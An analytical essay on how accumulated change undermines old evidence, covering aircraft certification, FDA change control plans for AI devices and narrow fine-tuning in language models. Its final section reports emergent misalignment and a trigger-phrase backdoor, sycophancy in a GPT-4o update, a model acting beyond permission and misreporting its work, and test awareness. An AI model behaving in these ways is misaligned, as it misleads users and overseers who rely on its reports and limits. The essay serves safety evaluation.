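Engineers can trace every effect of a change correctly and still lose sight of how far a design has moved, because they usually start from the version just before it. Suppose a manufacturer raises an airplane's thrust by 15 percent in each of five successive versions. None of these steps looks like a new airplane, but the increases multiply:

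| Version | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 101% |

The fifth version has twice the thrust of the original. Accumulated change, the total difference across a series of versions, weakens old evidence because the authority may have examined only the original in full. For each later version, it may have examined only the change and the affected area. The FDA similarly compared each device behind the DePuy hip only with its own predicates.

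### Two starting points

A regulator can compare a new version with its immediate baseline or with a fixed earlier design. The immediate baseline is convenient because the manufacturer has recent data on it and the differences are few. But if the limit on the change in thrust is 45 percent, version 3 in the table reaches it when measured against the original design, although no version reaches it when measured against its immediate baseline.

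A fixed reference has the opposite fault. Once version 3 has exceeded the limit, every later version exceeds it too, even one that makes a single trivial change to the version before it. Regulators who never move the reference will eventually require a new certificate for almost any change.

The FAA already adds up earlier changes when it decides whether a change is significant, but it has no settled practice of doing so when it decides whether a change is substantial. According to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, applicants have historically compared the change with the baseline to decide whether it is substantial, and the FAA's guidance on this is missing, confusing or contradictory. Some projects have gone ahead without anyone considering the question.

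### What the authorities proposed

The International Authorities Working Group, which brought together the aviation authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan, proposed that regulators judge whether a change is substantial by comparing it with a "reference type design" (FAA, *Changed Product Rule Recommendations*, 2022). This would be the design that first received the type certificate. A manufacturer could move the reference to a later version only by showing that the whole aircraft met all the rules in force on the date of application, with no exceptions allowing it to meet older rules instead.

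Resetting the reference to a later version is safe if that version has been examined in full. If the manufacturer in the example had commissioned a full examination of version 3, version 5 would be 32 percent above its reference instead of 101 percent above the original, and the 32 percent would fairly measure the change since the last full examination.

In the 2020 reform act, Congress told the FAA to consider a time limit after which nobody could amend a type certificate. The research organisation MITRE, in its independent study of derivative aircraft, advised against a limit and preferred to restrict how far manufacturers can negotiate over the most safety-critical rules. The authorities reached similar conclusions. A time limit would also fail to measure accumulated change, because a design unaltered for thirty years has none, however old-fashioned it is.

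The authorities did recommend regularly reviewing each new safety rule to decide whether it should have a date after which manufacturers could no longer claim an exception from it.

### The manufacturers' objections

In December 2024 the industry committee reported that it was "generally not in favor" of a reference different from the baseline. Its members agreed that the main consideration should be how much compliance work a change requires. But they expected the authorities to go ahead with the idea, so they drafted four recommendations that assumed the FAA would adopt it.

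One objection was that aircraft families branch. A manufacturer may develop two original models under one certificate and derive several versions from each, so a single reference would compare some versions with a design they never came from. The committee asked for a separate reference for each branch, which is sensible and still gives the authorities everything they wanted.

The committee also worried that if a manufacturer can move the reference only by meeting every current rule, it may decide never to have the whole product examined again and stay below the limit for as long as it can. The committee proposed letting a version become a reference while it still met some older rules, provided that it achieved the safety objectives of the newer ones. The authorities did not accept this. Their concern is understandable, since each exception would leave part of the new reference at an older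 standard.

Its third objection was that many aircraft already in production have changed so much that they would be near or over the limit on the day the FAA adopted a reference. Even a safety improvement could then require a new type certificate, and the design would have to meet current standards on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, which it might fail for reasons unrelated to flight safety.

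That is a good reason to exempt safety improvements, but the relief the committee drafted goes much further. It would exempt derivatives for special uses, such as firefighting or carrying oversize freight, any application made within five years of the new rule, and "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". Products already over the limit could grow by up to another 10 percent in thrust, weight, wing area and other dimensions. The committee also wanted a way to turn such products into references themselves, which it acknowledged would take additional work to justify. Unless that work amounted to examining the whole aircraft, the count would restart from a version that nobody had examined in full, which would defeat the purpose of having a reference.

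### The July 2026 definition

In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee revisited the question and proposed what it called a compromise. A reference type design would be a configuration whose compliance the manufacturer has documented for the whole product, on a certification basis acceptable to the FAA. "Acceptable" would mean one edition of the rules for the entire aircraft. The manufacturer could still use the exemptions and special conditions available for a new type, but could not use older rules for difficult areas. One certificate could have several reference type designs.

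The authorities therefore got their ban on exceptions, and the manufacturers got a concession on dates. In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to certify an airliner with new engines and plans to finish in December 2027. The project slips to December 2029. Because an application lasts five years, its effective date moves to February 2025, and the changed parts have to meet rules adopted in between, including a revised rule on system safety. The reference, however, stays tied to the rules of February 2023. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to keep meeting newer rules across the whole aircraft, including parts it never changed. The committee warned that planned safety improvements might then never happen.

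A reference can therefore be out of date by the time the FAA accepts it. In another example, a manufacturer applies in September 2016 and gets approval in August 2023. The aircraft meets the 2016 rules except for three on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments, where it follows older editions. The manufacturer later closes those gaps with two modifications and asks for the result to become a reference. The rules it meets would then be at least seven years old. That matters little if a reference only has to mark the last time somebody examined everything, but it matters more to anyone who hoped references would also bring old designs up to date.

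The two drafts also differ in which changes must be compared with the reference. In 2024 the committee proposed comparing every major change, but in 2026 it proposed comparing only those that are already significant. Suppose a manufacturer has just brought the structure of its airplane up to the latest rules, and then adds 8 percent to the weight. That is below the usual 10 percent mark, so the change would probably not be significant. Nobody would then have to compare the airplane with its reference until the next significant change, even if the extra weight took it past the limit.

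The committee offered its definition only in case the FAA goes ahead with new rules. Under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), renewed in March, the committee's task is still to evaluate whether new rules are needed.

### Thrust and weight as a single limit

Besides choosing an earlier version to measure a change against, regulators have to decide how much difference is too much. They want to know how much of the old evidence no longer applies, but nobody can work that out at the start of a project, so they need something easier to measure.

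The simplest candidate is a limit on one number, such as thrust or weight, much as some AI rules use the amount of training computation. Anyone can check it, and regulators in different countries will get the same answer. But thrust is a poor guide to how much of the earlier proof no longer holds. The committee argued in 2024 that extra thrust or weight alone reopens only the findings on performance, some on handling and loads, and perhaps some on structural strength.

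The committee gave examples of how far products have grown without anyone classifying the change as substantial:

- The Piper J-3 Cub, a light airplane, gained 188 percent in thrust under one type certificate.
- Airbus's single-aisle airliners gained about 30 percent in weight and thrust, with no change to the airframe or systems beyond a longer fuselage.
- The Cessna 560XL, a business jet, gained up to 87 percent over the initial certificate, while its fuselage and wingspan grew by around 20 percent.

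A 50 percent limit would have stopped the Cub and the Cessna but not the Airbus. The committee thinks a limit as high as 200 percent would be dangerous, because a manufacturer could redesign most of an airplane without reaching it.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look because they show how regulators classified past changes when applicants usually compared a change with the latest baseline, a practice the authorities want to replace. The committee also correctly remarks that the Cub is still recognisable as a Cub, but this has no bearing on whether its old test results still hold.

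Turbochargers show more clearly why a thrust figure can be misleading. Engines lose power as the air thins, and a turbocharger restores it, so adding one to a small piston airplane can easily double the thrust available at altitude while hardly anything else on the airplane changes.

The authorities had noticed a related unfairness in limits on weight. Suppose one company gives its first model a wing strong enough for heavier later versions, and another builds only what its first model needs. If both then add 30 percent to the weight, the first can reuse much of its structural proof and the second needs a new wing, yet the same limit applies to both. The working group concluded that the extent of the design change and of the renewed compliance work should come first, with the numbers only as an indication.

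### Three criteria out of five

The committee's alternative is to look at several features together. For airliners, a change measured from the reference would be substantial if it met at least three of these criteria:

1. The main physical configuration or overall construction changes, for example from a low wing to a high one or from metal to composite.
2. The airframe changes by more than a set amount, such as 40 percent in fuselage length, 30 percent in wing area or 5 degrees in wing sweep.
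3. Changes accumulate across critical systems until they extensively affect the overall architecture or the way the crew works with the aircraft.
4. The engines work on a different principle.
5. Thrust or maximum takeoff weight changes by more than 45 percent.

Helicopters would have lower limits for some of these, including 35 percent for power or weight. Moving an aircraft into another regulatory category would require a new certificate regardless of the count.

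The committee chose the percentages partly by looking at past projects. A 20 percent increase in one airliner's wing area had little effect on the amount of proof needed, while a 43 percent increase in another's had a large effect, so the committee set the limit between them, at 30 percent. It wants the FAA to put these figures in guidance rather than in the regulation, so that the agency can adjust them as technology changes.

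It then applied the criteria to old projects, without naming the aircraft. In one project, the manufacturer had replaced electromechanical instruments with integrated digital ones, enlarged the exposed wing by 37 percent, and raised thrust by about 92 percent and weight by 89 percent. Regulators had not treated the change as substantial, but the project meets three criteria and would now need a new certificate.

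A second airplane had gained 109 percent in thrust, 66 percent in weight, 41 percent in fuselage length and 40 percent in wing area. It also had electronic cockpit displays, digital engine control, electronically controlled spoilers and new flight control functions. The committee regarded the changes to its systems as evolutionary rather than changes of architecture, so the airplane meets only two criteria and would keep its old certificate. A stricter view of those systems would lead to the opposite result. The method's question is a better test than the number it replaces, but the answer can still depend on how one engineer interprets "extensively".

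Counting criteria can also miss large changes. An airliner whose fuselage is 39 percent longer, whose wing is 29 percent larger and whose weight is 44 percent higher could meet none of the five. A single drastic change may meet only one. The FAA's guidance lists converting an all-metal helicopter to an all-composite one as substantial, but the committee would delete that example because it meets only the first criterion, even though hardly any of the old structural proof would carry over. The authorities could keep a short list of changes that are substantial by themselves, as the committee already accepts for a move to another category.

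The scheme would not cover small airplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats until the committee has studied them further. The FAA would keep judging them from its existing examples, so the five criteria would not apply to the Cub, even though the committee's most striking argument for the criteria is based on it.

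## Can changes be approved before they are made?

Regulators normally judge a change after the maker has designed it. This works for a new wing or a new hip coating, but it is awkward for software that learns from data, because the maker may want to retrain it every few months as more patient records come in. If each retraining could need a new assessment, the maker may prefer never to retrain. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, paperwork and cost often lead makers in Europe to sell a fixed model, even though changes in patients and clinical practice gradually make it less accurate.

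The FDA can authorise changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. The FDA therefore reviews how the changes will be tested before anyone knows the results.

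### The legal basis

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A company therefore can't rely on planned improvements to get an unsafe or ineffective device cleared.

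Under the U.S. Code, only the version that the FDA cleared before any planned changes can serve as a predicate. If a company retrains its device five times and a competitor then cites that device as a predicate, the FDA has to compare the competitor's device with the version before the retraining. Like the fixed reference that aviation authorities want for aircraft, this rule keeps small losses over several retrainings from becoming the standard for the next device.

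The FDA has pointed out that the law covers all devices, with or without software, but the agency has finalized guidance only for AI-enabled ones. It issued that guidance in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Its guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, was still a draft in May 2026.

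### What goes into a plan

Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an alarm for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and warns staff when the patient is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first of a plan's three parts is the **description of modifications**. The alarm's maker would state here that it will retrain the model on more data, and that the new version will give fewer false alarms while detecting at least as many unstable patients. In the draft for devices in general, the FDA asks for "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can test, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.

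**The modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, it also includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, procedures for informing and training users, and plans for monitoring the device afterwards. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA also wants the maker to keep the test data inaccessible to the developers.

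In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how it will control the risks. An alarm that sounds less often would spare nurses many interruptions, but it might stay silent when a patient is deteriorating. The maker would need enough deteriorating patients in its test data to find out how often that happens.

The label should also state that the device has such a plan, so that users such as hospitals expect updates and know that performance may change.

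### Changes that still need a new submission

A plan covers only the changes it lists. In its clearance letter for Fibresolve, a program that analyses lung scans, the FDA (2025) explained that the ordinary test for changed devices applies if the maker departs from the plan. In that case, the maker is again the first to judge whether it needs a new 510(k).

Some changes don't belong in a plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists three such changes: software that keeps learning by itself, new intended uses and unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA Group's list appears to exclude fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations and most changes that may need new clinical data. The boundary is not entirely clear, because *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*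 (2024) counts slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable.

### Fibresolve's plan

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, checks CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. Its output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", which specialists use alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo procedure in 2024. In November 2025 the agency cleared a version that differed mainly in having the plan, with the original as its predicate.

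According to the public summary, Imvaria may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs other than images while keeping the scans. For each change, it must compare the new version with the prior one, using the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation. The new version must be non-inferior, meaning that it can be worse than the old one by no more than an agreed margin, which the summary does not give. For all three changes, the summary lists the same risk, a loss of accuracy or of the ability to work on new patients, and the same safeguards, a run on the test data and routine software tests.

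Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that adds a new model to the old one and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1, so the old evidence still applies to those patients. The paper, co-written by Imvaria's chief executive, dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's documents show it as added in 2025.

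The paper gives the limits that the summary omits. Fibresolve's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, had to be above 30 percent. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it leaves unflagged, had to be above 80 percent. The new version also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below the old one on either measure.

The 10-point margin is loose. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41 percent, so a version at 31 percent would miss about a quarter of the patients that version 1 caught. The fixed limits are tighter. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a version has to catch at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease in the test data to show a sensitivity above 30 percent, and version 1 caught 34. A fixed limit also keeps small losses from adding up over several versions, because every version has to catch at least 33.

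Both versions analysed the same 300 scans, with these results:

| Test scans | Patients with IPF | Caught by version 1 | Caught by version 2 | Patients without IPF | False alarms, version 1 | False alarms, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 83 | 34 | 37 | 217 | 29 | 26 |
| 137 thin-slice scans | 40 | 22 | 23 | 97 | 17 | 15 |

Version 2 passed because the plan only required it to be about as good as the earlier version. Its improvement was small enough to be due to chance, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. More than half the scans were thicker than Fibresolve's label allows. On the 137 that fit the label, version 2 caught one more patient and gave two fewer false alarms than the earlier version.

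### What if a retrained version fails?

The public summary contains no procedure for a version that misses the limits. Such a version would not be consistent with the plan, so Imvaria could keep selling the old version, try again, or submit the new one to the FDA in the ordinary way.

Allowing a company to try again after a failure makes it more likely that a poor version will pass by luck. A version with a true sensitivity of only 30 percent would catch 33 or more of the 83 patients about one time in 27. If a company tested ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 31 percent. The chance would be lower if the versions made similar mistakes, and higher if the company used each failure to adjust the next attempt. A plan could control this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new test data after a failure. Tahamtani-Omran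 and colleagues report one update and no failed ones.

### The FDA's doubts about the test data

Version 2 was tested on the same patients as version 1, and the FDA had doubts about that evidence from the start. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency pointed out that the scans and diagnoses date from 2005 to 2018, so the results may not apply to modern scanners or current diagnostic practice. It called the uncertainty about the device's benefits high and required Imvaria to study the device's performance on modern scans after it went on sale.

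The agency also disagreed with how the company had defined success. Imvaria compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of five experts who were told to diagnose only clear cases and caught just 13 percent of patients with the disease. It compared specificity with a fixed figure of 80 percent, an easier target than the experts' 96 percent. The FDA authorised the device anyway because it saw a small probable benefit for a disease that is hard to diagnose.

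Under the plan, Imvaria tests later versions by the standards of the original authorisation, and the 80 percent figure is among the limits that version 2 had to meet. If the original test was too easy, the tests of later versions will be too easy as well. A plan may make this problem last longer, because the maker no longer has to return to the FDA with each change.

### How many devices have plans, and how good are they?

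*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had a predetermined change control plan. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and said that unidentified barriers remained, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

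They also checked each plan for four elements, and found a list of modifications in 90 percent, a protocol in 83 percent, a scheme for notifying users in 74 percent and an impact assessment in 72 percent. The FDA recommends that every plan include an impact assessment, yet more than a quarter appear to lack one. But the researchers could see only public documents, and the plans that the FDA reviewed may be more complete.

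*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint covering devices up to April 2026, scored the public documentation of 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. For nine devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary did not match, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining.

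The preprint counts 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, many more than 43, probably because it includes devices without AI and covers a longer period. Plans are also becoming more common in radiology, where 22 of the 34 clearances came in 2025. The FDA (2026) has since put a category of imaging software in class II, and the category's name includes "with predetermined change control plan".

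### Can a plan replace a review of each change?

Supporters compare plans with the realistic alternative, which is often no update. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, improvements could be delayed while they wait for regulatory review. A plan also keeps the intended use almost fixed and limits the kinds of change, so the maker can know in advance which tests matter. Fibresolve is a good example because its two possible answers are easy to check against a final diagnosis.

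Critics reply that a test can reveal failures only on the kinds of patients and equipment it includes. Imvaria used hospitals that had not supplied its training data, which is better than holding back some patients from the same hospitals. But it used only two such hospitals, and about 82 percent of the scans that fit the label came from Siemens machines. Only about three came from Toshiba machines. If version 2 were much worse than version 1 on Toshiba scanners, this test would hardly show it, and a hospital that used them would receive the update without warning.

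Monitoring could catch such a failure later. According to PolicyRisk, section 515C lets the FDA require performance checks and notification if a device stops working as intended. But *AEGIS*, which proposes a monitoring system for medical AI, notes that makers don't have to report a gradual loss of performance to the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions. A doctor is also unlikely to notice that a program has begun to miss slightly more cases. Without required checks after each update, the test data may be the only protection.

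Many AI devices also start with little clinical evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 devices and found that those missing information on their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This is only an association, but it gives the FDA reason to ask for better evidence about the first version before it authorises changes to later ones.

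A plan is also limited to changes the maker can foresee, and the maker of a fast-changing product may not know what it will want to change in two years. The same limit would apply to the plans the EU has proposed for medical devices and to the pre-planned changes its AI Act already allows.

Devices that generate text are harder still, because their answers are rarely just right or wrong. Some developers use a language model as a judge to score the answers and choose between candidate versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for checking such a judge, and proposes that clinicians independently evaluate the chosen version. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how a maker should test an automated supervisor.

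## Does a small training change stay small in a language model?

Imvaria was able to check its new version of Fibresolve on 300 lung scans. But people ask a language model about almost anything, so a developer that retrains it to improve one kind of answer also needs to know how the retraining affected other kinds.

### One set of weights for every task

A language model lacks the separate parts and defined interfaces that keep many changes to an aircraft local. It uses the same layers and largely the same weights to write a poem as to repair software.

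A toy example shows how a side effect arises. Imagine a model with only two weights. Two numbers represent each request, and the model scores the request by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Request A is (1, 0) and request B is (0.6, 0.8). The developer wants a higher score on A, so training raises the first weight by 1. A's score rises by 1, but B's score changes too:

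1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

B's score rises by 0.6 although B was never in the training data. The rise would be zero only if the two requests did not overlap, for example if B were (0, 1).

In a real model, each answer has its own sensitivity to each of billions of weights. When a small training step changes one answer, the side effect on another still depends on how much the two answers' sensitivities overlap. A developer could calculate this overlap for any two requests it thought to compare, but not for everything users might ask.

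The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes from earlier work that the weights of fine-tuned models remain very close to those of their pretrained versions. Yet fine-tuning can turn a program that continues passages into an assistant that answers questions.

Some parts of a model version are easier to separate. A filter that blocks certain answers sits outside the weights, and a developer can test a new filter much as a supplier tests a new radio. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original ones fixed. Every request passes through it, so it can affect any answer even though it looks like a separate part.

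### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The best-known evidence of a narrow change spreading comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples where a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

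On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should rule over humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent. They also trained several other versions to find out what had caused the effect:

| What GPT-4o was fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers to the selected questions |
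|---|---|
| Nothing further | None |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | About 20% |
| Secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

The secure-code version shows that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. The security-class version is more informative because the assistant's code was the same and only the user's reason for wanting it changed. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly hand over bad code, and applied it elsewhere.

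Common safety tests would have missed most of this, because the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike one trained to comply with them. At a rate of 6 percent, by the formula for failure-free records, a tester who asked open questions would have needed about 50 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad one. For the version with the trigger phrase, a tester who didn't know the phrase would have needed more than 3,000 answers for the same chance.

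The effect varies between models. It was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and nearly absent in GPT-4o mini. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect at rates of up to 40 percent after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. It also reports the effect in a model with only half a billion weights, and after training with a single very small adapter.

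*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025, OpenAI) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find the cause. It found a pattern, associated with toxic characters in the training text, that largely controlled the effect. On this account, the model had already learned the bad character before fine-tuning, and the insecure code made it more prominent.

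Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether different learning schedules could teach a model the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, and found none that clearly did. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This resembles the toy model, in which the side effect depended on how much the two requests overlapped.

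Their most useful result for a developer is that the original model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. So the spread may be partly foreseeable, at least for test questions already written.

Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the misaligned model on only a few hundred harmless examples. This works because training on good examples also improves behaviour beyond what the examples cover. OpenAI has reported something similar in posts reproduced by Sulat, a third-party site. When it limited training in beneficial behaviour to conversations about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and other misbehaviour outside health. OpenAI described this as an early step. A developer would welcome such an effect, but it still means that old test results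 no longer apply to the new version.

These experiments show that the effects of a narrow training change can spread, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary development. The researchers chose training data that no careful developer would use on purpose, but a developer could do something similar by accident if its scoring procedure rewarded answers that only looked good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

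OpenAI made a mistake of roughly this kind in its own product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chat service. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

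That statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

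OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. In this case, each change had looked beneficial by itself. The international review of the 737 MAX had criticised a process that handled discrete changes well but cumulative ones badly, and OpenAI described much the same weakness. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward to confirm it.

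OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, and the results generally looked good:

- Its standard question sets, including those that test behaviour, raised no alarm.
- Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

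No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would therefore do well in the trial.

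The missing test matters even more for reusing evidence, because OpenAI had no sycophancy result for the old version to reuse or repeat. It had only users' experience with that version, and by releasing the update without a test, it in effect assumed that this experience still applied. Developers make the same assumption about every behaviour they don't measure.

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and hadn't announced it in advance. It concluded that no launch is small, and said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

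### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's tests caught a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

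The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done during a task. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and less prone to "laziness", or giving up easily.

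OpenAI had described the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, after changes that ranged from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. The next version lost at least part of that gain.

The press accounts don't give the size of the regression or explain how the two versions' training differed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. The case shows that a new model version can be more capable than its predecessor but worse in ways that matter for safety. It can't show how far the effects of any particular training change spread.

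Jain's comments suggest that the improvement led fairly directly to the harm. She said there was a trade-off between staying within scope and pursuing a task when the model "hits friction". If OpenAI had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, it might also have taught the model to work around missing permissions. That would be much easier to foresee than a change in political opinions after training on code, and a developer that rewarded persistence in this way would know to test again whether the model stays within scope.

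OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Changes with smaller side effects

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also saw regressions in its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The company adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, which Mowshowitz says partly fixed the jailbreak problem.

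Similar scores are some evidence that a large update can leave much of a model's behaviour unchanged. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can match its predecessor's score and still behave worse in use, so Mowshowitz takes the unchanged scores as a sign that the model got worse. The evidence doesn't establish that, because nobody has shown how much test awareness affected these scores.

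Even a change in capability can be hard to measure. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, with slight declines on some. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses.

Laboratory work gives clearer examples of narrow changes. Researchers can train a model to believe one false fact, or to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the effects are mostly confined to that subject. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes in behaviour after such training as localised. In the control experiments with insecure code, most of the retrained versions also showed no broad misalignment. They did not get worse at anything the researchers measured, but they may have had side effects that the researchers did not measure.

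A small change inside a model can also produce a striking change in its behaviour. Developers make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by training an ordinary model further. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests whether this training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has. The researchers triggered those methods inside the original model at suitable moments, without altering its weights. This closed up to 91 percent of the performance gap between the original model and the reasoning model on mathematics problems.

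If that is right, much of what developers learned about the original model's mechanisms may carry over to the reasoning model. Test results carry over less well, because what a model tends to do depends on both which methods it has and when it uses them.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

Behavioural tests cover only what somebody thought to ask, so researchers also look for changes inside the model, an approach called model diffing. Most methods use activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text. Researchers run two versions on the same text and compare their activations, much as engineers compare strain gauge readings from an airplane with its old wing and its new one.

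Raw activations are hard to interpret, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A person or another model can then label a feature by reading the text that triggers it. If a feature becomes much more active in the new version, it is a candidate for what the training changed.

Fine-tuning brings in new text as well as new weights, and either could explain a difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a way to separate the two effects. Researchers start with an autoencoder trained on the original model, then retrain it in stages, first on the original model with the fine-tuning text, next on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text.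 They can then see at which stage a feature changes.

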